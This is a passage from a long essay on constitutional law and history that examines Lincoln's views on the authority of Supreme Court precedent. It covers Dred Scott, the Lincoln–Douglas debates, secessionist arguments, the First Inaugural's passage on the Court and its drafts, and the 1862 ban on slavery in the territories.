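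Lincoln's test differs most sharply from the modern Court's approach in constitutional cases. The Court says that *stare decisis* is weakest in these cases because only the Court can readily correct its mistakes. Congress can fix a misread statute by passing another one, but correcting a misreading of the Constitution otherwise requires an amendment. Lincoln thought that a fully settled constitutional decision could be changed only by amendment. Taken literally, his rule would protect a settled precedent from the Court as well as from Congress.

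Roberts's factors help justices decide whether to overrule a case. Lincoln's conditions were for voters and politicians who could not overrule a decision but wanted to know whether they had to accept it as final.

Critics doubt that the factors restrain the justices much. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) calls the majority's treatment of precedent "grossly misleading". *A President Unbound*, published online by the California Law Review, objects that the Court gave precedent little or no weight.

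### Objections to Lincoln's test

Joshua Dunn, introducing Lincoln's *Speech on the Dred Scott Decision* for the website Teaching American History, observes that few if any decisions would ever count as fully settled on Lincoln's terms. Treated as a checklist, the five conditions are very hard to meet together. *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which held segregated public schools unconstitutional, was unanimous, but it rejected the "separate but equal" doctrine, which the Court had upheld in 1896 and Southern states had followed ever since. On the day of the decision, a segregationist could have said that *Brown* broke with steady practice and so was not yet settled.

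This is a real weakness of the test. Reaffirmation reduces it, because a good decision that starts out controversial can become settled as the Court repeats it. Lincoln also said only that a decision meeting all his conditions would probably deserve acquiescence and that one failing all of them did not, never that the conditions were the only way for a precedent to become settled. Most precedents meet some of the conditions but not others, and he left those to judgment.

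Lincoln did not say who decides when a precedent is settled. If the Court decides, it can declare its own rulings final, which is close to what Douglas wanted. If each citizen decides, people will tend to consider the rulings they dislike unsettled. Some of the conditions, such as the number of dissents or reaffirmations, are easy to check, but bias and public expectation are matters of opinion.

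*Slaughter* shows how widely informed people can disagree about whether a precedent is settled. Roberts wrote that the First Congress had settled the president's power to remove officials in 1789, and he quoted Senator Daniel Webster calling it "a settled point" in 1835, although Webster tried to change it. Congress restricted removals after the Civil War, but Presidents Andrew Johnson and Ulysses Grant objected, and the Court later treated their objections as proof that presidents had never acquiesced. The dissenters could point to *Humphrey's*, a unanimous precedent more than ninety years old. They also read *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) as applying and expanding *Humphrey's*, while the majority read *Morrison* as undermining it.

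Lincoln's best answer is that a mistake about whether a precedent is settled does limited damage. He offered no resistance to *Dred Scott* and said only that Republicans would do what they could to get the Court to overrule it. A citizen who wrongly treats a settled question as open may waste a vote or a lawsuit. The answer is weaker when the mistaken person is a president, because a president commands the army.

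Reaffirmation has its own danger, because a court can repeat a mistake. The six justices who had voted down the Missouri Compromise could have done so again in a second and a third case, and over the years their error would have come to look respectable. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision behind "separate but equal", lasted fifty-eight years, and many later rulings relied on it. If age and repetition had fully settled it, then under Lincoln's sentence about amendments the justices in *Brown* should have left segregation alone.

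Paulsen denies that anyone can fairly quote Lincoln for that conclusion. He says Lincoln feared that repetition would make *Dred Scott* harder to remove but never agreed that it would make the ruling binding on everyone. Lincoln's hedges support this reading, but they also strengthen the first objection, because Lincoln cannot treat a precedent as fully settled and still let people reopen it whenever they are sure it is wrong.

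A better version of the test would consider what the Court did each time the question came back. Repetition is good evidence when new judges hear the arguments again and reach the same answer, but not when they only cite the earlier case. According to Roberts, the justices applied *Humphrey's* only once after 1935, in a 1958 case with a single paragraph of constitutional analysis. *Humphrey's* remained a precedent for another sixty-eight years.

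## Opposing a precedent by votes and laws: the debates with Douglas

Lincoln ran against Douglas for the U.S. Senate in 1858, a year after arguing that *Dred Scott* was not yet settled. State legislatures then chose senators, so each man asked Illinois voters to elect legislators from his party. They spoke all over the state that summer and met in seven formal debates between 21 August and 15 October. Douglas made Lincoln's attitude to the Court one of the main issues of the campaign, and Lincoln had to say what he would do about a precedent he did not accept.

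### What Lincoln said he would do

Douglas attacked Lincoln over the Dred Scott decision in Chicago on 9 July. Lincoln replied the next evening, in *Speech at Chicago, Illinois*, that he was not resisting the decision. Taking Scott from his master would interfere with property, he said, and he did not propose to do that. He was only "refusing to obey it as a political rule". If he were in Congress, he would vote to ban slavery in a new territory in spite of the decision. Republicans also meant to get the decision reversed, "and we mean to do it peaceably".

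Scott had been free for more than a year by then, so the real challenge to Douglas was Lincoln's promise to vote for a ban. In a speech at Springfield on 17 July, which Paulsen quotes, Lincoln complained that Douglas wanted every citizen and member of Congress to vote, and the president to use his veto, in line with the decision.

Lincoln did not explain how the vote in Congress would help to reverse the decision. The Supreme Court can reconsider a question only when someone brings it a parallel case, one with different parties that raises the same legal question, and a new law could produce such a case. If Congress banned slavery in a territory, a slave whose owner had taken him there could sue for his freedom under that law, and the justices would have to follow *Dred Scott* or overrule it. The Court overruled an earlier decision in this way in 1941, after Congress banned child labour a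 second time. A Congress that treated the 1857 opinion as final would pass no new ban, and the Court would have fewer chances to reconsider it.

By provoking new cases too early, the plan might also have helped to settle the precedent Republicans wanted to remove. The same six justices would probably have struck down the new law, and Lincoln had said in 1857 that a doubtful precedent could become settled if the Court kept reaffirming it. Paulsen points out that Lincoln did not say in Chicago whether officials could keep enforcing a ban after the Court had held it unconstitutional.

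So the plan depended on new judges. Presidents nominate justices and the Senate confirms them, so a party that keeps winning elections can change the Court as its members die or retire. Douglas had benefited from a faster version of this. He joined the Illinois Supreme Court in 1841, which is why Lincoln always called him "Judge Douglas". At Quincy on 13 October, according to Paulsen, Lincoln argued that Douglas owed that seat to a concerted political effort to overturn one of the court's decisions.

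At Quincy, Lincoln also repeated what he had said in Chicago. He opposed *Dred Scott* as a rule of political action, meaning a ruling that voters, legislators and presidents must follow in their own decisions, but he thought it improper to interfere with the judgment. Paulsen thinks Lincoln's position hardened during the campaign. He points to the "House Divided" speech of 16 June, in which Lincoln called on voters to overthrow "the present political dynasty", and he thinks Lincoln counted the Court as part of it. Lincoln's language was harsher than in 1857, but he proposed only ordinary political measures against the decision, and these hardly changed between July and October.

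### Douglas's case for finality

Douglas refused to discuss whether Taney was right, arguing that it made no difference. At Jonesboro on 15 September, he got a laugh by declining to prove that the Chief Justice understood the law better than Lincoln did.

Douglas began his argument with the purpose of courts. In the passages Paulsen quotes from Jonesboro, he said that people who cannot agree on a point take it to a tribunal, which decides it for them. There is little reason to go to a tribunal if the losing side can carry on the dispute as before. This argument had obvious force in 1858, because Congress had debated slavery in the territories for decades and each compromise had broken down. A ruling that bound only the Scotts and Sanford would have left the national dispute unresolved.

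Douglas then asked whether Lincoln was not as bound by a decision he disliked as by one he agreed with. This is his best argument. Nobody needs a court's authority to make him do what he already thinks right, so a court that binds only those who agree with it has no authority. Douglas said that courts had often ruled against him on questions of law, and that those rulings had bound him as much as if he had helped to make them.

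At the fifth debate, on 7 October, Douglas warned in *Lincoln-Douglas Debates Five (Galesburg); Douglas Rebuttal* that if Lincoln destroyed public confidence in the Court, people would feel free to disregard its decisions and the laws, and violence would replace judges. He accused Lincoln of appealing from the Supreme Court "to every town meeting" to use popular prejudice to win a Senate seat, and asked what Lincoln would do there, since the Senate cannot reverse a judgment. He also complained that Lincoln wanted the Court's decisions to bind Democrats but not Republicans. Modern scholars who defend judicial supremacy make a more careful version of the same case.

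Lincoln already agreed that people must obey judgments they dislike. But Douglas extended this argument from judgments to precedents without acknowledging the change. A man who loses a lawsuit has to pay, but if he is later elected to Congress, he does not have to vote as though the judge's reasoning were correct. Douglas needed a separate argument that precedents bind legislators, and the only one he had was the need to settle public disputes.

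Whether a court can settle a dispute this large is partly a question of fact. Sixteen months after *Dred Scott*, the decision was a leading issue in the most closely watched election in Illinois. Douglas could reply, correctly, that men like Lincoln were keeping the dispute alive. But it's hard to see why he expected Republicans to drop their party's main aim because six justices had called it unconstitutional.

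Douglas's warning about mobs is weaker. His question about the Senate is easy to answer, since a senator can vote for a new law and vote on the president's nominees to the Court, neither of which involves violence. Some people will hear "the Court was wrong" as "ignore the Court", but Douglas made that confusion more likely by using the same name for a vote in Congress and an attack on a courthouse.

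### The next decision

Lincoln's main reply started from Douglas's refusal to discuss the merits of the decision. In the first debate, at Ottawa on 21 August, he said Douglas supported it only because a court had made it, and that to Douglas a decision of the Court was "a Thus saith the Lord". Lincoln's point was that someone who accepts this ruling purely because of its source has also accepted the Court's next ruling, before he knows what it is.

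In *Dred Scott*, the Court had held that neither Congress nor a territorial legislature could keep slavery out of a territory. Lincoln was concerned that a second decision could hold that no *state* could keep it out, which would make slavery lawful in Illinois. He had warned in the "House Divided" speech that Illinoisans might go to sleep expecting Missouri to become free and wake to find that the Supreme Court had made Illinois a slave state. Such a ruling would need public acceptance, and Lincoln charged Douglas with preparing the way for it by teaching people that they must accept whatever the Court decided.

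At Freeport on 27 August, Lincoln formally asked Douglas whether, if the Supreme Court decided that states could not exclude slavery, he would accept that decision and follow it "as a rule of political action". According to Paulsen, Douglas said the question amazed him. He said the Court would never decide this because it would be "an act of moral treason" that no justice could commit.

The two men then argued about an article in the *Washington Union*, which spoke for the Buchanan administration. On 17 November 1857 the paper had claimed that owners had a constitutional right to bring slaves into free states. Lincoln cited the article to show that the idea was in circulation. At Galesburg Douglas replied that he was the first man in Congress to denounce it, and that Senator Toombs of Georgia had answered that nobody in the slave states south of the Potomac held such a view. This was a fair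 defence against the charge that he secretly wanted slavery in Illinois, but it did not answer Lincoln's question. According to Lincoln's account in Chicago, Douglas held that he might argue against a position before the Court ruled on it, but would then abide by the decision until the Court reversed it. On that principle, he would have to accept the article's view if the Court adopted it, even though he had denounced it.

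Lincoln tried at Galesburg to show that Taney's own words led to the second decision. Paulsen reproduces the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. No state constitution or state law can destroy a right that the U.S. Constitution distinctly and expressly affirms.
2. The U.S. Constitution distinctly and expressly affirms a right of property in slaves.
3. Therefore no state constitution or state law can destroy the right of property in slaves.

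Lincoln took the first premise from the Supremacy Clause, which places the Constitution above state law. He took the second from Taney's opinion but did not believe it. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the first is too broad. A right can appear in the Constitution and still limit only the federal government. In *Barron v. Baltimore* (1833), the Supreme Court had held that this was true of the Fifth Amendment, which Taney used to strike down the Missouri Compromise. A judge who accepted all of *Dred Scott* could therefore still have let Illinois keep its ban on slavery.

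The Court could have reached Lincoln's conclusion by other routes, however. Article IV of the Constitution entitles the citizens of each state to the "privileges and immunities" of citizens in other states, and a slaveholder might claim that owning slaves was one of them. *Lemmon v. People*, then in the New York courts, concerned whether that state could free the slaves of an owner who was only travelling through. New York's judges rejected the owner's constitutional arguments in 1860, but Paulsen thinks Taney's Court might well have accepted them. Many historians doubt that there was a conspiracy to spread slavery to the North. Lincoln said he believed there was one but did not claim to know it. His argument needed only the possibility of a second decision, because he was testing what Douglas's principle required.

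Douglas never said whether he would obey. At Galesburg he insisted that every member of the Court held the opposite view. At Quincy he said the Court could not "degrade itself so low" as to make a decision it knew to be unconstitutional, and someone in the crowd called out that people had said the same about *Dred Scott* before the ruling. Douglas began to defend the ruling on Black citizenship, then stopped and said he would not be drawn into the merits.

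Douglas could have answered consistently that he would obey the second decision as well, and would campaign for a constitutional amendment to undo it. In Illinois that answer might have lost him the election, which is probably why he avoided it. Lincoln therefore showed that Douglas's principle could have a consequence Douglas was unwilling to tell voters he would accept, but not that the principle contradicted itself. By calling the imagined ruling treason, Douglas also revealed that he had some way of telling a bad constitutional decision from a good one without asking the Court.

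The argument works only against unlimited deference. A senator might presume that the Court is right and still refuse to follow a ruling that is recent, divided and plainly mistaken. She would accept most rulings on trust without committing herself in advance to the next one. Lincoln's own position was close to this.

Lincoln, like Douglas, had committed himself to obeying court orders he had not yet seen, though his commitment reached fewer people. He accepted the judgment against Scott because a court had given it, even though he thought it wrong, and the same reason would have applied to the next wrong judgment. If the Court had ordered a particular man in Illinois back into slavery, Lincoln's principle would have required him not to interfere.

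The harm in deferring to the Court also depends on what is at stake. In his main speech at Galesburg, Lincoln said the real difference between the parties was whether slavery was wrong. Douglas had said he did not care whether voters in Kansas accepted or rejected slavery, and Lincoln replied that nobody who thought slavery wrong could say that. Letting the Court settle the question would have seemed a small concession to someone who saw slavery as one local institution among many. But Lincoln saw slavery as a wrong that was about to spread into new territory, and he thought deferring meant helping it spread.

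### Jackson's veto and Jefferson's letter

Lincoln repeatedly cited Jackson, whom Douglas had applauded for vetoing the national bank after the Supreme Court upheld it in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). At Springfield on 17 July he also read out a letter by Thomas Jefferson, another hero of Douglas's party. Jefferson wrote it in 1820 to William Charles Jarvis, who had sent him a book that treated judges as the final arbiters of all constitutional questions. Jefferson called this "a very dangerous doctrine" that would put the country under "the despotism of an oligarchy". He wrote that judges were as honest as other men "and not more so", that they had the same passions for party and power, and that they were more dangerous because they held office for life and did not answer to voters.

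Jefferson went further in his letter than Lincoln did. He objected to judges having the last word at all, and he made no exception for precedents settled over many years. Lincoln seems to have noticed the difference, because he told his audience that he himself had said "never quite so much as this." The letter was useful mainly for embarrassing Douglas, who answered the point about Jackson in his rejoinder at Galesburg but did not mention Jefferson.

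Douglas said Lincoln had misread Jackson. The Court had ruled that Congress could charter a bank, and had left it to Congress to decide whether one was necessary. Jackson obeyed the existing charter until it ran out, but declined to approve a new bank when Congress proposed one. The Constitution allows Congress to do many foolish things, Douglas argued, and nobody is obliged to vote for them. In his view, Jackson had refused to use a power the Court had upheld, while Lincoln wanted Congress to use one the Court said it did not have.

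Paulsen, who rejects Douglas's general view of the Court, calls this distinction sound. In his terms, Jackson used his own reading of the Constitution as a shield and Lincoln used his as a sword. A president who fully agreed with *McCulloch* could still have vetoed the bank as a waste of money, but no member of Congress could vote to ban slavery in a territory without going against the holding in *Dred Scott*. The veto therefore does not give Lincoln an example of someone *acting* against a precedent.

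Jackson's reasons support Lincoln much better. Even Douglas said that Jackson opposed the new bank "on Constitutional grounds as well as those of expediency", so Jackson disagreed with the Court as well as thinking the bank a bad idea. In the veto message, which Lincoln had quoted in 1857, Jackson argued that even if the Court's opinion "covered the whole ground of this act", it should not control the other branches. As worded, this principle applies equally to vetoes and to votes for laws. If Douglas really approved of it, he needed to explain why it should apply only to vetoes, and the fact that Jackson had needed it only for a veto did not explain this.

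He could have pointed out that a veto takes away nothing the Court has said belongs to anyone, because no citizen has a right to a national bank. A law against slavery in a territory, however, would take away what the Court had called the owner's constitutional right, and each owner would have to sue to get it back. A legislature that is free to pass such a law can also legislate against a ruling that protects an unpopular minority, whose members would then have to sue one at a time.

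On the other hand, judges can check a law more easily than a veto. Nobody could have sued to make Jackson sign the bank bill. A slaveholder who lost his slaves under a new ban could have sued at once, and Lincoln had promised to respect the judgment if the slaveholder won. Lincoln's general argument is therefore stronger than Douglas's, as long as judgments actually protect the people who win them, though Douglas has the stronger argument about what Jackson did.

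### Who was inconsistent?

Each man also accused the other of contradicting himself. Both accusations grew out of another question Lincoln asked at Freeport, whether the settlers of a territory could lawfully keep slavery out before they formed a state. *Dred Scott* implied they could not, but Douglas had built his career on saying they could. He answered that slavery could not survive "a day or an hour" without local police regulations, so settlers who opposed it could elect a legislature that would keep it out by "unfriendly legislation", whatever the Court said about the abstract right.

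At Jonesboro Lincoln attacked this through the oath that legislators take to support the Constitution. He argued that a legislator who believes the Constitution gives owners a right to hold slaves in the territories cannot keep his oath while helping to defeat that right, and must even vote for any laws needed to protect it. Douglas turned the argument against Lincoln, who said that he obeyed the decision and would raise no mob against it. By that reasoning, Douglas replied, Lincoln would be "a perjured man" if he did not vote to establish slavery in the territories.

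Paulsen credits Douglas with a good debating point, but it depends on using "obey" in two senses. Lincoln obeyed the judgment by leaving Scott alone, though he did not believe that the Constitution contained the right Taney had found in it. His argument about oaths applied to people who believed in that right, so it did not apply to him. Douglas could show that Lincoln was guilty of perjury only by assuming that an oath to support the Constitution is an oath to support the Court's reading of it, which was the point in dispute. But if Lincoln's oath bound him to the Constitution as he understood it, he faced the harder question of why an officer with the same oath should carry out a judgment that the officer thought unconstitutional.

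By the last debate, at Alton on 15 October, Democrats were putting Lincoln's question to Douglas too. *Dred Scott* had split the party, and many supporters of President Buchanan wanted laws to protect slavery in the territories. *Collected Works of Abraham Lincoln. Volume 3* (1953) records that before Douglas had begun his speech, a Dr Hope, from a faction hostile to him, interrupted to ask whether territorial legislatures ought to pass such laws. Douglas said his speech would answer the question, and went on to accuse Lincoln of "a crusade against the Supreme Court".

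In his reply, as Paulsen quotes it, Lincoln said that he at least wanted to reverse the decision openly. Douglas, he said, was for "legislating it out of all force while the law itself stands", and Lincoln called this the most monstrous doctrine he had ever heard from a respectable man. Lincoln hated slavery, but he accepted that Congress had to provide a fugitive slave law because he believed the Constitution entitled owners to recover slaves who escaped. If settlers could withhold legal support from the constitutional right to hold slaves in a territory, he argued, Northerners could withhold it from the right to recover fugitives. On that reasoning, he said, there was no greater abolitionist in the country than Douglas.

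Lincoln also wanted to pass laws against a decision that was still standing, which can make his criticism of Douglas look hypocritical. But Lincoln said the decision was wrong. Douglas said it was right to obey the decision and that it bound every good citizen, yet he also said settlers could make it worthless.

Paulsen calls Douglas's position unprincipled, but part of it is easier to defend than he allows. The Court had held that Congress could not ban slavery in a territory, but it had not ordered anyone to pass police regulations to support slavery. A legislature that passes no law is declining to use a power, as Jackson did when he vetoed the bank, so Douglas's distinction at Galesburg fits this part of his doctrine quite well. It does not fit "unfriendly legislation", which means passing laws, and which Douglas recommended because it would keep slavery out. He was proposing to use legislative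 power to defeat a right that the Court had recognised, which he had told Lincoln no good citizen could do.

The Illinois legislature elected Douglas, although Lincoln's side had probably won more votes among the public. Southern Democrats saw as clearly as Lincoln did that a right to hold slaves was worth little if a hostile legislature could refuse to pass laws protecting it. Douglas lost their support when he ran for president in 1860, partly because of his Freeport answer.

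## The First Inaugural and the laws that contradicted Dred Scott

Lincoln won the presidency in November 1860, after the Democrats had split between Douglas and a Southern candidate. He swept the North but won almost no votes in the slave states. Four days after the election, South Carolina's legislature called a convention to consider leaving the Union. Republicans had promised to keep slavery out of the territories, which the Supreme Court had said Congress could not do. Some Southern politicians argued that the promise itself violated the Constitution.

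### The secessionists' use of *Dred Scott*

Paulsen quotes two senators who made this argument carefully. One of them, Alfred Nicholson of Tennessee, noted that Republicans said they would leave slavery alone in the states because the Constitution recognised it there. On 24 December 1860 he asked why they would not say the same about the territories, where the Supreme Court had given slaveholders the same rights as the owners of any other property. He complained that Republicans had "repudiated that solemn adjudication" and meant to keep agitating until they got it reversed. This fairly described what Lincoln had told audiences in 1858.

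Nicholson wanted new, unalterable amendments that would write the principles of *Dred Scott* into the Constitution. He warned that without them, most people in Tennessee would want to leave the Union. But if the Court's word was already final, the South did not need an amendment to confirm it. Nicholson explained that the South wanted "repose", which it could not have while Republicans kept the question open. Douglas had defended the Court's finality by arguing that people go to a tribunal to end a dispute, but Nicholson was admitting that the Court had not ended this one.

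Judah Benjamin of Louisiana spoke a week later, on New Year's Eve. He argued that courts can settle constitutional disputes about property but not those about a state's political rights. If the Senate agreed to seat only one of South Carolina's two senators, he thought, no court could make it grant the state the two seats guaranteed by the Constitution, so the state would be entitled to withdraw. He applied the same reasoning to the territories, which South Carolina had helped to pay and fight for, and where it claimed a right to have slave property protected. Benjamin conceded that this right was "not put down in the Constitution in quite so clear terms" as the right to two senators. But he said that the whole South believed in it, the Supreme Court had endorsed it, and no tribunal existed to enforce it. He concluded that the state had to judge for itself whether the other states had broken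 the bargain and what to do about it.

The last step of Benjamin's argument fails on his own terms. If Congress banned slavery in a territory, a slaveholder could take his claim to court as a property dispute. But in December 1860, South Carolina was leaving the Union over a ban that Congress had not passed and that the justices would probably have struck down. Benjamin also condemned the Republicans on the Court's authority and then made each state the final judge of the remedy, which is hard to reconcile with judicial supremacy.

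Paulsen warns against giving constitutional theory too much weight among the South's many grievances. He still argues that if judicial supremacists are right, the South had a just constitutional cause for seceding, so anyone who thinks the Union was right to fight has to reject judicial supremacy. This doesn't follow, because a person can believe both that Congress must accept the Court's reading of the Constitution and that no state may leave when Congress refuses. Douglas, who held both views, had defended the finality of *Dred Scott* more stubbornly than anyone else in the North, and he supported Lincoln against the secessionists until he died in June 1861.

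### The passage of 4 March 1861

By inauguration day the states of the lower South had formed the Confederacy. In his First Inaugural Address Lincoln asked whether anyone had denied the South a right "plainly written in the Constitution". If a majority ever took such a right from a minority, he said, that might justify revolution, and certainly would if the right was vital. But the Constitution does not expressly say whether Congress may ban slavery in the territories or must protect it there. Benjamin had admitted nearly as much. Taney, however, had written that the Constitution "distinctly and expressly affirmed" the right to own slaves, so people who accepted the Court's opinion could tell Lincoln that he was denying a plainly written right. Lincoln therefore had to explain how much authority that opinion carried.

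Lincoln began with "the position assumed by some" that constitutional questions are for the Supreme Court to decide, without naming anyone who held it. He granted that the Court's decisions bind the parties to a suit, then turned to their effect on everyone else.

Lincoln said that the other departments of government owe the Court's decisions "very high respect and consideration" in parallel cases. For a president deciding whether to sign a bill like the one Taney struck down, this respect would require studying the opinion, taking seriously the chance that the judges are right, and having a reason for departing from it. Lincoln did not say how strong that reason must be. If the president is still convinced that the judges were wrong, he may sign. Lincoln mentioned only "departments" here, so he left open what ordinary voters owe the Court.

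Lincoln then used "precedent" in an unusual way, saying that a mistaken decision might be overruled "and never become a precedent for other cases". In 1857 he had treated every decision as a precedent from the start, with more or less authority according to circumstances, but now he spoke as if a decision became a precedent only later. The two statements are consistent if by "precedent" in 1861 he meant what he had earlier called a settled precedent.

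Lincoln then said, in the sentence people quote most often, that if decisions of the Court are to fix government policy, the people will have "ceased, to be their own rulers". But he qualified this claim in several ways.

Lincoln was speaking of "vital questions, affecting the whole people", such as slavery in the territories. The Court could presumably fix policy on lesser matters, such as the meaning of a clause about shipping contracts, immediately and without anyone losing much self-government. But Lincoln did not say who decides which questions are vital, and people are likely to consider a question more vital after they have lost on it.

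Lincoln objected to policy being "irrevocably fixed" by the Supreme Court. Strictly, no ruling is irrevocable, because the Court can overrule itself and the people can amend the Constitution. Even Douglas had said only that he would abide by a decision until the Court reversed it, so Lincoln was attacking a more extreme view than his main opponent held. In 1861 the difference was small in practice, because the slave states could block any amendment and the justices served for life, which left voters no quick way to undo a ruling.

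The words "the instant they are made" make timing part of Lincoln's objection. A decision the Court announced last week differs from one it has reaffirmed over many years, so the objection is consistent with what he had said in 1857 about fully settled decisions.

Lincoln was also speaking of "ordinary litigation between parties, in personal actions". Scott had sued Sanford for assault. Scott was the only party with any interest in defending the Missouri Compromise, and he could not speak for Congress or for the states that wanted the territories free. A National Review article relied on Lincoln's phrase while the Supreme Court was considering *King v. Burwell*, a challenge to federal health insurance subsidies. The law professor William Baude had suggested that if the Obama administration lost, it could apply the ruling only to the people who had sued and keep paying everyone else's subsidies.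 The article replied that Lincoln had private lawsuits in mind, whereas in *King* a cabinet secretary was a party, and she could hardly continue a policy the Court had held unauthorised. The government won the case in 2015, so nobody tried Baude's suggestion. The reply is reasonable, but it does not settle the point, because Lincoln limited a judgment to "the object of that suit" as well as to its parties, and the object of a suit against the government may be only the plaintiffs' own money.

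Lincoln finished politely, saying he intended no "assault upon the court, or the judges", who had a duty to decide the cases before them and were not to blame if others used their decisions for politics. Taney, who was about to swear Lincoln in, was there to hear this. Paulsen calls the remark perhaps a little disingenuous. In 1858 Lincoln had accused the Court of taking part in a plan to spread slavery. Justice Wayne had also written that the country's peace required the justices to settle the constitutional questions, so they had done more than decide a private lawsuit that politicians then exploited.

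### What Lincoln dropped and added after 1857

The inaugural does not name *Dred Scott* or mention any of the five conditions from the 1857 speech, including those concerning the divided vote, the appearance of bias and the false history. Lincoln also left out his earlier concession that fully settled decisions should control general policy until the people amend the Constitution. Paulsen takes the inaugural to mean that the Court's decisions bind the parties, deserve respect from everyone else, and have no further authority. Lincoln's words allow that reading but do not require it. The phrase "the instant they are made" suggests he thought time and repetition could sometimes make a difference.

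The larger change is in Lincoln's reasoning. In 1857 he argued that Dred Scott was a weak precedent, which implied that a better decision would have deserved acquiescence. By 1861 his argument was that the people lose the power to govern themselves if the Court's answer to a vital question in a private suit fixes policy the day it is issued. That objection applies even when the ruling is unanimous and correct. Lincoln therefore no longer had to prove that Taney was wrong, but he now needed to explain why voters should be free to reject an answer that the Court had got right.

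In 1857 Lincoln described refusing to accept a fully settled decision as revolutionary, but in 1861 he said a minority might be justified in revolution if a majority took away its plainly written rights.

### From "despotism" to "that eminent tribunal"

Lincoln had a draft of the address printed before he took office, and the Library of Congress, in its *Abraham Lincoln papers*, dates the first printed draft, with his handwritten revisions, to January or February 1861. He showed the speech to very few people. They included his old friend Orville Browning, the Washington journalist Francis Blair and Senator William Seward of New York, according to *Abraham Lincoln's First Inaugural Address*, on the website Abraham Lincoln's Classroom. Browning expected South Carolina to attack Fort Sumter at the first attempt to supply or reinforce it. He wanted the South to be plainly in the wrong when that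 happened, and Lincoln cut a clause at his suggestion. Seward, whom Lincoln had beaten for the Republican nomination and was about to make Secretary of State, sent a long list of changes on 24 February that he hoped would help to soothe the public mind. Those changes are the subject of Michael Kelly's *William Henry Seward* (2003).

Until this late stage the sentence about the Court was much harsher. In the draft wording, which Paulsen reproduces from Douglas Wilson's study of Lincoln's writing, the people would have turned their government over "to the despotism of the few life-officers composing the Court". Lincoln had told an audience in 1858 that Jefferson's attack on judicial "despotism" went further than his own, but here he came close to repeating it. In the final version a "candid citizen" must confess that the people have "practically resigned their government" to "that eminent tribunal".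 The change shifts the blame from despotic judges to careless citizens.

Seward objected to the tone, but he was a critic of the Court himself. In 1858 he had told the Senate that Republicans would "reorganize the court, and thus reform its political sentiments and practices".

The revision changed the meaning as well as the tone. The draft that Paulsen prints has neither "the instant they are made" nor the words about ordinary litigation. Under that draft, it would be despotism for the Court to fix any vital policy irrevocably, no matter how old the ruling was or who the parties were. Paulsen also prints a softened version that mentions litigation but still lacks "the instant they are made". This was probably an intermediate version, to which Lincoln added the phrase before he spoke. If so, the words that do most to reconcile the inaugural with his 1857 position were among the last he added.

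### Majority rule, and what rights are for

Lincoln led up to the passage on the Court with an argument about majorities. When the Constitution doesn't expressly answer a question, he said, people divide over it, and the government must stop unless one side gives way. Since unanimity is impossible and permanent rule by a minority is "wholly inadmissible", he concluded that the only true sovereign of a free people is a majority "held in restraint by constitutional checks" and changing as opinion changes. He aimed this mainly at secession, arguing that a minority that leaves whenever it loses a vote teaches a smaller minority within it to do the same.

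Paulsen points out that the argument also applies to judges. Nine justices, or the five who form a majority, are a very small minority, and if they can settle vital questions permanently, a minority rules. The discarded word "despotism" had made this link explicit, since Lincoln said that anyone who rejected majority rule must turn to anarchy or despotism.

Paulsen also suggests a more urgent motive, which is that the Court might have ruled on the war itself. President Buchanan had told Congress in December 1860 that secession was unconstitutional but that the federal government had no power to stop it by force. Taney's Court could plausibly have agreed. If such a ruling had fixed national policy the moment the justices announced it, Lincoln could not have fought to keep the Union together.

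A natural objection is that constitutional rights exist to restrain majorities. People go to court over their rights because they can't win the vote. If the majority decides what the Constitution means wherever the text is not express, a right is safe only when nobody can plausibly dispute it, and a majority that wants to take the right away will find grounds for dispute. Many rights rest on general phrases such as "due process of law", which somebody has to interpret. Lincoln accepted that constitutional checks restrain the majority, but he let the majority judge the extent of that restraint, except as it affected the parties to a suit. He also lacked the support of most voters, having won a majority of electors with about 40 per cent of the popular vote.

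This reply can be partly answered. Under Lincoln's rule, members of a minority who sued and won would keep what they had won, and the majority would go on losing lawsuits until it gave up or persuaded the judges. That restrains the majority, but slowly, and only helps people who can afford to sue. *Dred Scott* is also poor evidence that courts protect the weak. The minority it protected owned slaves and had dominated national politics for decades, while the slaves had no vote and now could not sue in federal court either. The reply therefore weakens the general claim that majorities should settle every unclear question far more than it weakens Lincoln's narrower objection to letting one private lawsuit settle a vital question at once.

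### The ban of June 1862

On 19 June 1862 Lincoln signed an Act banning slavery in all the federal territories. He had promised in 1858 to vote for such a ban if he were in Congress. The Act had no exceptions for existing slaveholders and no period of gradual emancipation. Congress took its wording from the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, which had banned slavery north of the Ohio River. In substance the Act did what the Missouri Compromise had done, over a larger area, and it was unconstitutional if *Dred Scott* was binding law.

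The legal historian David Currie (2006) found that nobody mentioned *Dred Scott* in the congressional debates. John Crisfield of Maryland came nearest when he called the bill an unjustified interference with property and asked how long it would be before Congress took away some more valuable right. Thaddeus Stevens of Pennsylvania answered critics by saying that the bill was no different from the one that had ended slavery in the District of Columbia that April. Benjamin Thomas of Massachusetts pointed out that Congress had paid owners in the District, up to an average of $300 for each person freed, but offered nothing in the territories. George Fisher of Delaware replied that there were hardly any slaves in the territories to pay for.

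The two laws also differed in their constitutional basis. The Constitution lets Congress legislate for the seat of government "in all cases whatsoever", which is broader than its power to make "needful rules and regulations" for territory. Senator John Hale of New Hampshire had relied on this in March when he argued that nobody could doubt Congress's power over the District, whatever the Court had said about the territories.

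Hale brought up *Dred Scott* again on 3 June, over a bill to ban polygamy in the territories. He suggested that the bill seemed contrary to the decision, but said he would go along with it if the committee chairman thought it was all right. Senator James Bayard of Delaware answered that he thought *Dred Scott* was different, but did not explain why. Congress was banning slavery in the territories in the same weeks, and by Currie's account no one raised the case against that ban.

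Paulsen thinks Congress and Lincoln were silent because they were so sure the ruling did not bind them that they saw no need to discuss it. Currie's other findings point to a simpler explanation, that most of the people who used to raise constitutional objections had left with their states. The same Congress passed land grants for homesteads and colleges with little constitutional debate, though Buchanan had vetoed both on constitutional grounds. Objections that had blocked bills for decades disappeared across the agenda, including many unrelated to the Supreme Court. The New York Times' *Emancipation and the Opening of the American Frontier* (2020) quotes a Connecticut editor who saw the irony of secession at the time and wrote that "Rebel insanity has resulted in suicide."

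The silence is awkward for Lincoln as well as for the Court. He had said that the other departments owed the Court's decisions very high respect and consideration in parallel cases, and a territorial ban was as close to a parallel case as Congress could come. Republicans had been arguing about *Dred Scott* for five years, so they had considered it. But Congress passed the Act without stating any reason for thinking the Court wrong, and Lincoln's formula seems to require at least a stated reason.

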